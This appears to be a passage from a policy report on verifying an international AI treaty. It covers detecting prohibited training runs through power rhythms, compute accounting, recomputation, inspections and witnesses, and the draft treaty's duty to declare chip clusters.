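Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated loads that do not train a model. Three were a power controller that cycled between two levels, an inference service whose requests arrived in regular bursts, and a non-AI program that repeated itself at a similar pace. The other two did all or most of the calculations of training without producing a changed model. Three more elaborate classifiers, which had perfectly separated ordinary training from inference, each labelled every one of the five loads as training at least 97 percent of the time. A better classifier could not solve this completely, because loads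 that draw the same power at the same moments give identical readings.

Datacenter equipment can also produce regular power swings of its own. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the chip's own power management and appeared whenever its load varied. The 0.40 Hz cycle in Dominion's records falls within this range. This is probably a coincidence, because the power controllers on separate chips are not synchronized. If 10,000 chips swing in step, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, but if they are out of step, it is only about 100 times as large. But other equipment can produce a swing that reaches the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes a much faster oscillation, at almost 15 Hz, that came from an area full of datacenters and lasted about two hours. The owner of one facility traced it to backup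 power units.

Lawful AI work can also produce a rhythmic power draw. In batch inference, an operator runs a model on many prepared prompts, for example to evaluate the model, and the chips may repeat the same synchronised steps for hours. Machines that only process prompts may show the same pattern when demand is steady. If the alternative to prohibited training is batch inference, the likelihood ratio of an alarm could fall from 96 to nearly one. If the alternative is permitted training, the ratio is about one, because permitted and prohibited runs can have the same rhythm.

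Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of known rhythms for each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with the hum of their own instruments. They note that compiling the list requires access to the equipment.

The absence of an alarm does not rule out training either. The power draw of some large jobs swings only once every tens of seconds, far slower than the slowest rhythm the detector looks for. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. But most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which is inference and need not show a training rhythm at any speed.

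### How large was the run?

Even a correct detection does not show whether the training exceeded the compute threshold. The rhythm shows how often a job repeats its steps, but not how much computation each step contains. The depth of the swing is a poor guide to the number of chips. A swing of 3 MW could come from 10 MW of chips whose power falls by 30 percent, as in Ko and Zhu's model, or from less than 4 MW of chips whose power falls by 80 percent, as in *EasyRider*.

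The rhythm's duration is more informative. If the 10,000-chip building in the earlier example showed the rhythm for 40 days without a break, its chips could have done about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to exceed a limit of 10^25. However, a series of smaller, lawful jobs could leave much the same trace.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a chip's total energy use puts only a loose limit on how much computation it could have done, because the energy needed for one operation varies. On an A100 chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even with 16-bit numbers throughout, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A chip that uses 200 watts for computing with 16-bit numbers could therefore be doing between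 0.9 × 10^14 and 1.8 × 10^14 operations a second.

The three researchers then asked how much undeclared work could go unnoticed if the verifier knows the total energy and accepts that the declared work really ran. Their upper limit is

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine's capacity. For each operation that the machine could have done at full capacity, the uncertainty is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) = 0.46 picojoules for the declared work and 0.13 for overhead such as idle power. The lowest measured cost of an extra operation was 0.51 picojoules, which gives

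(0.46 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16.

The verifier therefore cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because the chip is faster in some other formats. This limit is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the worst value for every uncertainty at once. In a demonstration, the hidden work came to 0.41 of capacity.

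With several further checks and assumptions, including recomputing the declared work, the limit falls to 0.059. These include a trustworthy reading of the chips' clock speed, which no verifier can get today. Even a limit of 0.059 would not rule out a violation under the strictest proposal. If the A100 figures carried over to the 10,000-chip building, 5.9 percent of its peak speed would be 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days.

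### The missing meter

All these methods need a meter or trustworthy counters at the site, and a verifier who has only found the building has neither. The site-wide detector needs the least equipment, since one meter on the incoming supply may be enough. The current probes go around the power cables of a single chip, inside the server, so a site with 10,000 chips would need thousands of them or a good way to choose which chips to watch.

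The electricity company is the outsider most likely to have useful readings. Dominion's instruments picked up the rhythm from the grid, and their records covered a whole year. A verifier with similar records could in principle examine the months before a site was found, but only if the instruments were close enough to distinguish the site from its neighbours. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which a state with something to hide is unlikely to allow.

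Without such an archive, a meter cannot show what the chips did before inspectors installed it. To find out, they would have to examine the chips and records in the building and question the people who worked there.

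## Checking chips, records and witnesses inside the site

If the operator lets inspectors into the building, they can count the chips, copy the logs and question the staff. Some of what they find may bear directly on what the chips did, but most of it will be records written by the people under suspicion.

Baker and colleagues designed their four checks for operators who have already declared their work. Nobody has declared any work at this site, so the inspectors must first ask for a written account of which jobs ran, when, and on which chips. Then they can check whether the account is accurate, whether the work it describes was lawful, whether it covers all the chips' time, and whether the operator has more chips elsewhere. An operator with something to hide will target the check that is easiest to fool, so the investigation is only about as reliable as its weakest check. An operator could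 also hide half of a banned run from one check and half from another, so a cautious verifier would look for violations half as large as the treaty's limit.

### The chips and where they came from

Inspectors count the chips first because the later calculations depend on that number. H100 servers usually hold eight chips each, so 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. Inspectors can open a random sample instead of every server. If one server in twenty held something other than what the operator had listed, a sample of 60 would include at least one such server about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves and stop anyone from moving equipment until they have finished.

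Inspectors also need to know what type of chip each server holds. A chip's published speed may be false, particularly if the chipmaker is in the same state as the operator. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a suspect chip with a familiar one or, for more precision, stripping a few chips layer by layer and scanning the circuits. They also borrow a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a nuclear facility with its plans to check for hidden rooms or pipes. In a datacenter, inspectors would look for a locked hall, an extra network cable or a power line that bypasses the meter.

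If the treaty has a register of AI chips, the next step is to check the serial numbers at the site against it. This might show that chips the owner had reported as scrapped are still running, or that 12,000 chips went to a building that now holds 10,000, so 2,000 are elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret datacenters. Few companies make the chips, and training spread over many small sites may escape a search for large ones. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites immediately. Verifying a chip's location by timing its signals to servers around the world would first require better protection against tampering.

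The register is good evidence of whether somebody hid the chips, but not of what the chips did.

### Logs, stored models and staff

An operator can delete a log in seconds but needs days to move a thousand servers, so a second team should secure the records while the first counts the hardware. The most useful record is probably the job schedule, which lists when each job started and stopped and which machines it used. The storage system's own list of files can show the parameter snapshots that a large training job regularly saves so that it can resume after a fault. A series of changing snapshots from one job on 9,000 chips over several weeks would be hard to explain as anything but training.

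Since the operator can edit its own logs, the inspectors should collect copies from places that are harder to alter together, such as backups, network equipment, customers' files and the company that replaces failed chips. On the first day, they can also take a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses hashes to protect secrets, since the verifier holds only the hash while the operator keeps the file and must later produce it unaltered. Hashing reveals changes made after the inspectors take the hashes, but it can't show that somebody falsified a log the week before.

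A stored model shows that somebody, somewhere, trained it. The inspectors can read the number of parameters from the file, which is half of what they need to estimate the size of the run. Training takes about three times the computation of inference, or six operations per parameter for each token:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds a limit of 10^24 but not one of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would exceed both. Inspectors cannot work out the number of tokens from the parameters alone. They need the training record, which consists of the snapshots, code, data and settings. If they don't have the record, the operator can also claim to have got the model from somebody else.

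Witnesses may fill some of the gaps, because a large run involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the datacenters. But a state could restrict a secret run to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and fewer people will need to know as AI systems do more of the engineering.

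The same researchers suggest ways to protect staff who want to talk. The operator would send all the relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier, each for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Each employee could read the operator's account of their work there, on a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen neither can see. If the account says an engineer spent the spring on a recommendation system that the engineer has never heard of, that is strong evidence that the account is wrong. Rewards may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Some people may invent allegations to get a reward, so the verifier should pay only for those it can confirm independently.

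A witness can report only what they could observe. An electrician may remember months of steady full load but not know what the chips computed. An engineer can name the model, but may have a grudge or misjudge the size of the run. Inspectors do best to ask for details they can check, such as a file name or the date a fault stopped the run.

### Balancing the account

With a chip count and a written account, the inspectors can do what specialists call compute accounting. It works like checking a shop's till against its receipts. The unit is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour:

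unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − idle time − confirmed work

Suppose the 10,000-chip building has been open for 200 days. The operator served half a trillion tokens a day with a model that needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, for a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips worked at 20 percent of their peak speed, each chip-hour provided 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the service took 27.8 million chip-hours. The operator also ran some scientific simulations, which the inspectors have confirmed.

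| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 24 hours × 200 days) | 48.0 |
| Idle time, from electricity records | −9.0 |
| Serving customers | −27.8 |
| Scientific simulations | −5.0 |
| Unexplained | 6.2 |

At 40 percent utilisation, a chip-hour of training provides 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the unexplained time could have held

6.2 million × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

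That is almost nine times the strictest proposed limit but just below a limit of 10^25. With 8-bit numbers, the chips could have done about twice as much computation, which would have exceeded both limits.

A remainder above the threshold proves that the account has a gap large enough to hold a banned run, but not that one took place. The operator may have lost some logs, left chips switched on while they waited for repair, run a secret but lawful service for a ministry, or failed to document dozens of small permitted runs. The remainder equals the whole building's work for 26 days, and 26 consecutive days with no records would be much more suspicious than a few missing minutes in every hour. But even such short gaps could conceal training, since a run can stop and resume from a saved snapshot.

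The result also depends heavily on the assumption of 20 percent. Baker and colleagues convert confirmed work into chip-hours like this:

chip-hours accounted for = confirmed operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

They warn that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programmers' skill. If the inspectors assumed 40 percent, the customer service would account for only 13.9 million chip-hours. An honest operator would then have 20.1 million left to explain, enough for a run of 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the inspectors accepted a figure of 20 percent from an operator who really achieves 40, the operator could hide 13.9 million chip-hours. Inspectors can narrow the range by comparing the site with similar services elsewhere or by running the operator's software themselves.

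For this building, a limit of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 0.69 million chip-hours. To rule out a single run of that size, the inspectors would have to account for 98.6 percent of the building's capacity, which seems unrealistic when so much of the accounting relies on estimates. Ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP would require a little under 86 percent, which is much more plausible. Scher and Thiergart say the aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, and admit that this is hard to do with most methods of checking what chips did.

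The entries for confirmed work also need to make commercial sense. For example, Baker and his co-authors think it would be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

### Running part of the work again

Recomputation is a way to confirm the entries. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in their memory, while the developer kept a full record of each training run. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask for the matching records. If an operator had trained a model in secret, its fingerprint would have no matching record. The inspectors would then check the records they did receive by running parts of them again:

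1. The operator hands over hashes of the whole training record, which prevent later changes.
2. The inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random.
3. On computers that both sides trust, they load the earlier snapshot of a pair and run the recorded code on the recorded data.
4. They compare the result with the later snapshot. If the two agree within a small margin, the record of that stretch of training holds up.

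Checking a random sample of a training record takes much less work than checking all of it. If a record has 1,000 stretches and a tenth are false, checking 30 at random finds at least one false stretch about 96 percent of the time. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, checking those 30 takes about 208,000 chip-hours, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s.

Later researchers looked for ways to cheat. An operator could join parts of two genuine runs and present them as one, leaving a single false stretch at the join. A check of 30 stretches in 1,000 has only a 3 percent chance of including that stretch. Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend running tests that need little computation on every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters. Recomputation establishes that the recorded work gives the recorded result, but not that nobody could have produced such a record without doing the work,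 and they say a verifier must show both.

Two defences against false training records draw on experiments by Choi and colleagues in 2023. One requires the developer to start from verifiably random parameters and use the training data in a verifiably random order, which makes a false record much harder to construct. The other uses the fact that a model briefly remembers the examples it has just seen. If a snapshot of the model shows no such memory of the data that supposedly came just before it, the record is suspect. Experiments with these defences are still limited. The random order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning when the model produces its own training data as it goes along, because the developer can't shuffle data that don't exist yet.

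The code needs checking too. An operator could declare a program as training a model when it only copies in finished parameters hidden in the data. To account for unexplained chip-hours, an operator could claim to have run one lawful job many times, or pad the declared program with useless calculations that the chips never did.

An honest record can fail the test as well. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Baker and his co-authors list six causes of such differences in inference and a fix for each, such as using whole numbers instead of decimals. Repeating inference exactly therefore looks feasible. For training, the inspectors would have to accept small differences and know from tests how large they can be when the record is honest.

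The largest obstacle may be finding computers that both sides trust. Under the proposal, the verifier would supply and operate the machines, while the inspected party would control what leaves the room. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and Baker and his co-authors still list building such clusters as work to be done.

At an undeclared site, recomputation can only test records that the operator kept and hands over, so it is best at confirming an innocent account. If inspectors recover the record of a banned run, they can also use recomputation to show that the recorded training produced a particular model, but they need logs or witnesses to show that the training happened on the site's chips.

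### Equipment for watching the site afterwards

Inspectors inside the site can also prepare to monitor future work by installing network taps, which copy the data passing along cables between machines. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but these links can carry terabytes a second and manufacturers often build them into the same package as the chips. Links between servers carry about 100 GB a second and are easier to tap. Even there, one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it must keep only a sample or process the data as they arrive. Baker and colleagues say nobody has yet solved the harder problem of working out from this traffic whether the machines ran only the declared program.

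In Cankaya's design, the taps send the verifier only hashes. The operator stores the traffic, and the verifier later picks random samples to be examined in a sealed room with no outside connection. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room. Cankaya thinks the equipment could be built from off-the-shelf parts and would like it to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, so the parties would have to test the system for innocent errors and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

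Cryptographic proofs may eventually replace some of this examination. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets an operator commit to one model and then prove that this model produced a particular reply, without revealing anything about the model's parameters. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

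Generating the proofs takes a great deal of computing. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. Per token, this takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof is much easier. An ordinary processor can check the 18.78 MB proof for a 1,024-token request in about 21 seconds.

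If proving a reply takes 72 times as much computation as producing it, proving every reply would require 72 extra chips for each one that serves customers. Proving one reply in a thousand, chosen by the verifier, would add only about 7 percent. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses spot checks within each proof and works with models as companies normally run them, including their usual number formats and shortcuts. In tests on five models, it did not wrongly reject any of the millions of calculations it checked.

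A proof of inference covers only the reply in question. The operator could prove every conversation on 6,000 chips while training a banned model on the other 4,000. Lui therefore pairs such proofs with measures to account for undeclared computation. The proofs are also weak evidence about the past. If an operator produces one today for a conversation dated March, it shows that the model would have given that reply, but the operator may have invented the conversation.

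Power meters could belong to the same system, but any monitor is vulnerable while the verifier is setting it up. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recorded permitted work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. It still detected ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault.

### What inspectors could use today

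Inspectors could count chips, copy files, audit accounts and interview staff as soon as they had permission, because other kinds of inspector already do these things. Nvidia and other companies also sell chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that lets one party run an agreed program on another party's data without seeing the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined state, because researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections.

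FlashProve is a prototype, and its developers do not promise that the published design, the version they checked mathematically and the working code all match. Recomputation has worked in limited experiments but has never settled a dispute between governments. Taps that can confirm what a whole cluster did, computers that rival states both trust, and proofs that cover the largest training runs in full are still ideas.

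Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, and David (in Somerville) still found the technical tools unready in December 2026. For now, a verifier at an undeclared site would depend mostly on witnesses, paper records and disks. But more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the technical methods in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, divide the methods into those based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They expect that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research and testing, with officials and companies involved.

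### How much each find proves

The table ranks possible finds by how much they prove about prohibited training, with the strongest first.

| Find | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a training record that inspectors have partly re-run, and logs that place the run on these chips | Almost directly, that this training happened here and how large it was | Whether the operator had permission or an exemption |
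| A training record without the finished model | That a run of a certain size was probably under way | Whether it went past the threshold |
| Detailed testimony that inspectors have partly confirmed | The parts they confirmed | The rest |
| A large model without a training record | That somebody trained it | Where, when and with how much computation |
| Unexplained chip-hours above the threshold | That the operator's account is incomplete | What the chips did in that time |
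| One witness or document without support | Little, but it tells inspectors where to look | Whether it is true |
| The chip count | What the site could do | What it did |

The top entry is such strong evidence because planting a false training record that survived recomputation would be far harder than forging a memo about a secret model, as a rival government could, or inventing a conversation, as a dismissed employee could. Inspectors can also check whether the site had enough unaccounted-for chip time for the recorded run. A run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, which would fit within the 6.2 million unaccounted for in the example.

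Some of the other rankings could change with the details. A document that lists a model's size, its training data and the dates of the run may be stronger evidence than an anonymous file of parameters, especially if the operator wrote it before anyone suspected the site. A single witness can also be decisive by telling inspectors where to find a backup disk.

### When the run is already over

At al-Kibar, inspectors arrived nine months after the strike and still found uranium particles in the ground. Computation leaves no such residue. A chip's working memory empties when the power goes off, and inspectors could not tell a chip used for a banned training run from one used over the same months to answer users' questions. The finished model is also easy to remove, since even one as large as DeepSeek-R1 fits on a single disk.

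In the example building, an inspection that takes a week to arrange could miss a three-day run of 10^24 FLOP and give the operator four days to remove the evidence. With a 29-day run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier has a better chance of arriving while the snapshots are still on the disks.

If the operator deletes records, inspectors depend on whatever it missed or could not reach. Missing logs are suspicious, but companies also delete data for legitimate reasons, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their prompts. Cost is a poor excuse for deletion, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing such data for a month costs about one ten-thousandth as much as processing it. A treaty could require declared sites to keep records, but that would not recover records from an undeclared site.

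Confidentiality limits access even when the records survive. The files that would prove a banned run are stored alongside customers' data, a company's most valuable models and perhaps military secrets. One compromise is to let an agreed program examine the files on trusted computers and report only whether they pass. But inspectors who see only a pass or a fail cannot follow up on something unexpected, such as a folder whose name matches a witness's story. If they see more, they may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Baker and his co-authors suggest that AI systems could eventually examine the files, since people can erase an AI system's memory afterwards.

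If an operator has enough warning, inspectors may be able to count the chips exactly but find no evidence of what they ran. The verifier then has a case only if the treaty forbids the hidden chips themselves.

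## When an undeclared datacenter is itself a violation

A treaty can ban undeclared AI chips outright. Scher and colleagues propose that every party declare each group of AI chips above a very small size and open it to monitoring. Under that rule, an undeclared datacenter full of AI chips is a violation, whatever the chips were computing. This is the best reply to the argument that finding such a datacenter proves little, and it succeeds in establishing a failure to declare. The IAEA's board relied on a similar duty to declare when it found Syria in breach in 2011.

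### What the draft agreement requires

The duty applies to what Scher and colleagues call a covered chip cluster, meaning any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on jobs together. Three standard servers of eight H100s each in one building qualify, but two do not. Ten H200s would exceed the memory limit, with 1,410 GB against 1,280 GB for 16 H100s, even though they compute no faster than ten H100s.

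Each party would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find every such cluster in its jurisdiction, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected, and the party must update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. A broken chip counts as a working one until that body certifies its destruction, so an operator can't explain missing chips by saying they were scrapped. Owners keep their property, and large datacenters can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

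The technical body monitors the declared sites continuously. It can choose among resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices on the chips, re-running declared work, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. If no combination of these gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because so few chips are little use for a banned training run. At 50 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, they would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Hobbyists rarely own that many, and smaller clusters would be even harder to find. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

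A party that suspects another of hiding a site first asks for an explanation. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first party can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it.

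The need for the council's approval is a serious weakness because approval requires consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory. A formal finding of violation seems to need the same consensus. Scher and colleagues compensate by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and see everything the technical body learns. That may convince each government of what the other is doing, but it doesn't give either a way to prove it to the rest of the world.

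### Two charges that need different proof

| What the verifier must show | Failure to declare | Prohibited training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents, together or working together | Enough chips for the run |
| Responsibility | The chips are in a party's jurisdiction | A party, or somebody in its jurisdiction, did the training |
| Duty | The deadline has passed and the register omits the chips | The run exceeded the threshold without an exemption |
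| Use | Nothing | The chips trained a model |

Inspectors can prove that a datacenter was not declared by opening its servers and checking the register. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and location of computing resources among what verifiers could check now or in the near future. The evidence is hard to remove, since an operator with 24 hours' warning would struggle to move 1,250 servers off the site while officials search the lorries.

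Records of use are much less exact, even at sites that cooperate. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log the chip-hours each job uses, along with its user, model and data. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent when companies have a strong incentive to cheat. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 6 percent error equals the computing power of 60,000 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, twice what Scher and colleagues would allow for an entire training run.

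Responsibility is also easier to establish, because each party must ensure that every covered cluster within its jurisdiction is in a declared facility. The host state is therefore in breach even if a foreign tenant owns the chips or smugglers hid them from the government. The breach is less damning, however, because the state may not have known about the cluster.

### What each charge justifies

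The council may respond to a violation with extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, or "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. Scher and colleagues do not specify which response each violation deserves, so it is important to distinguish failing to declare a datacenter from conducting prohibited training.

If a university has three undeclared servers in a basement, it should be enough to register them and move them to a monitored facility. A hidden hall with 10,000 chips justifies an immediate inspection, and the verifier can reasonably insist that the machines stay off until they are monitored. Neither response requires proof of training. A verifier whose main aim is to prevent a banned run can therefore rely mostly on the duty to declare, which lets it have the chips turned off before it investigates.

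The draft distinguishes punishing a state for prohibited training from punishing it for an undeclared datacenter, but only narrowly. It presumes that unauthorised AI development exceeding the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. It does not presume this of a cluster that is merely undeclared. A party may take Protective Actions only on credible evidence that somebody is pursuing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty. But the violations that can count include breaches of the article on declaring chips. A government that found 10,000 hidden chips might argue that nobody would hide so many except to pursue superintelligence.

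Except in emergencies, force is supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. The state that found the site would apparently judge for itself whether there was an emergency, and the council would review the decision later. If the state was wrong, it might have bombed an undeclared datacenter that was only used for weather forecasting.

### Where the rule is weak

An operator could put 25 groups of 16 H100s in 25 different buildings. Each group would be within the limit, but together they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days if the slow connections between buildings caused no delay. Scher and colleagues would forbid parties to split clusters to avoid the rule, and would treat chips that work on jobs together as one cluster. But a violation is easy to prove only when the chips are in one place, because a verifier who finds one of several buildings must show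 that its chips were working with the others, which again requires evidence of use.

The term "AI chip" is also uncertain. The draft definition may include hardware made for other purposes that works well for AI, and it leaves the details to an annex that does not exist yet. Chips that can only mine cryptocurrency should fall outside it. An animation studio's graphics cards might fall inside, since 54 cards with 24 GB of memory each have more total memory than 16 H100s. If the studio honestly thought its cards didn't count, finding them would lead to a dispute about the definition and would be poor evidence of concealment.

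Under the draft, military sites must be declared too. They would get lighter monitoring, with more automatic equipment and less access for foreign inspectors, but an intelligence agency would still have to list its supercomputer. Governments may well refuse to do this. A full exemption would remove much of the rule's value, because a host could claim that any discovered site belonged to the army, as Syria did about al-Kibar. The verifier would then have to disprove the claim without any right to go inside.

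Even a party that means to comply may have unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a government cannot register chips it doesn't know about. The head of the technical body could also lower the limit immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk, and the drafters mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible later limit. A laboratory with 12 chips might therefore break the rule overnight without buying anything. The draft's timetable is inconsistent too. All covered clusters must be registered within 120 days, but a planning table in an appendix gives day 100 for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents and year two for clusters of 16. A party with an unregistered cluster of 20 chips in month six would be in breach even though it was roughly following the appendix's schedule.

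The party's response helps to distinguish a mistake from concealment. A party that overlooked a site can say so within the five days and add it to the register. A clerical error is much harder to believe if the chips' serial numbers match ones the party had reported as destroyed.

Datacenters built before the treaty get no special treatment, because Scher and colleagues regard the existing stock of chips as dangerous in itself. But whether a training run was legal still depends on when it happened. Suppose inspectors discover the 10,000-chip building from the earlier example on day 200, and find records of a 10^25 FLOP training run that finished a month before the treaty began. That run was legal, even though the state failed to declare the building.

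A datacenter's absence from the register is also not a breach until the register is due on day 120, although the ban on large training runs appears to apply from the first day. Before that deadline, the building could do about 4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, forty times the limit for one run. The drafters consider an alternative with a deadline in the first 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and in the next 30 for those above 10,000, but they worry that a staged timetable would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

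A state outside the treaty has no duty to declare its datacenters. The treaty would normally bar parties from selling it AI chips, so a large AI datacenter there might show that a party had broken the export rule, but the state might also have acquired the chips before the treaty or made them itself. Parties may take Protective Actions against states outside the treaty too, but they would need evidence of what the datacenter is for. Its absence from the register doesn't provide that evidence, because the state never agreed to join the register.

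### Plan A and its critics

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a different arrangement called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and the two countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which means each side's newest datacenters are located where the other could destroy them.

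*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a commentary on the Plan A scenario, explains that governments and auditors would track major chip flows and large datacenters, on the theory that frontier training needs too much hardware in one place to stay hidden. Inside the monitored sites, Plan A would remove the fast network between racks, periodically wipe the machines' memory, and re-run a sample of the recorded traffic. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for similar checks, so the two plans differ more in how they treat hardware outside those sites. Under the draft, keeping more than 16 H100s at an undeclared site is a breach. Plan A depends more on the total hidden capacity, and its most optimistic estimate is that about 0.1 percent of the world's computing power would go unmonitored.

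A small hidden share of computing power could still matter. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions about the proposal, Larsen (2026) estimates that a period of rapid AI-driven progress would go about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power (plausible range 3.5 to 8). If that held for a secret project, one with a tenth of its rivals' chips would progress at about a sixth of their pace. Larsen adds that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain quite uncertain.

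One online reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan expected that the American and Chinese governments would be able to build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders have. Another feared that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so counting large datacenters would not help much.

If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a monitoring limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes training much more efficient, a far more intrusive rule than requiring chips to be declared.

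Plan A allows a lot of additional computing power while preventing its use for research into more capable AI. Larsen reports that Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder", because governments or companies could quickly redirect these known chips if the rules broke down. Larsen suggests a version that relies mainly on limiting computing power, which he thinks would be more enforceable. That seems right, because if a treaty capped the number of chips a state could own, a verifier could prove a breach by counting them, even at declared sites.

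Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make computing visible to governments but gives no decision procedures. Once somebody found an undeclared datacenter, the parties would still have to decide who could order it shut and on what evidence. Scher and colleagues at least provide deadlines and a council, despite the vetoes.

### The cost of a low limit

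A low limit makes a large undeclared site much more suspicious. With a limit of 16 chips, an operator with 10,000 undeclared chips has 625 times the limit and cannot plausibly claim to have miscounted. If the limit were 10,000, the same operator could claim to be just under it, and the verifier would have to count almost every chip to prove otherwise.

A low registration threshold also covers universities, hospitals, small companies and perhaps animation studios. If, for illustration, a country had 50,000 clusters just above the limit and 2 percent of them were unregistered, there would be 1,000 violations, possibly without a single banned training run among them. A small undeclared cluster would then be strong evidence that its owner failed to register, but very weak evidence of anything worse.

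Foreign inspectors could not investigate so many cases. Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and satellites cannot pick out clusters this small. The host government would have to do most of the searching, with inspectors checking its work. A rival that suspects the host of cheating has little reason to trust that search. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse powers to centralise AI chips and monitor their use, though they think an uncontrolled race would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

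One compromise would be to keep the registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents but require continuous monitoring only above, say, 1,000. A university that forgot to register might pay a fine, while a hidden datacenter with 10,000 chips would still be a clear breach. Whether this is safe depends on the training limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, which is uncomfortably fast for unmonitored chips. They would need about 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a treaty with that limit could exempt most small operators from continuous monitoring.

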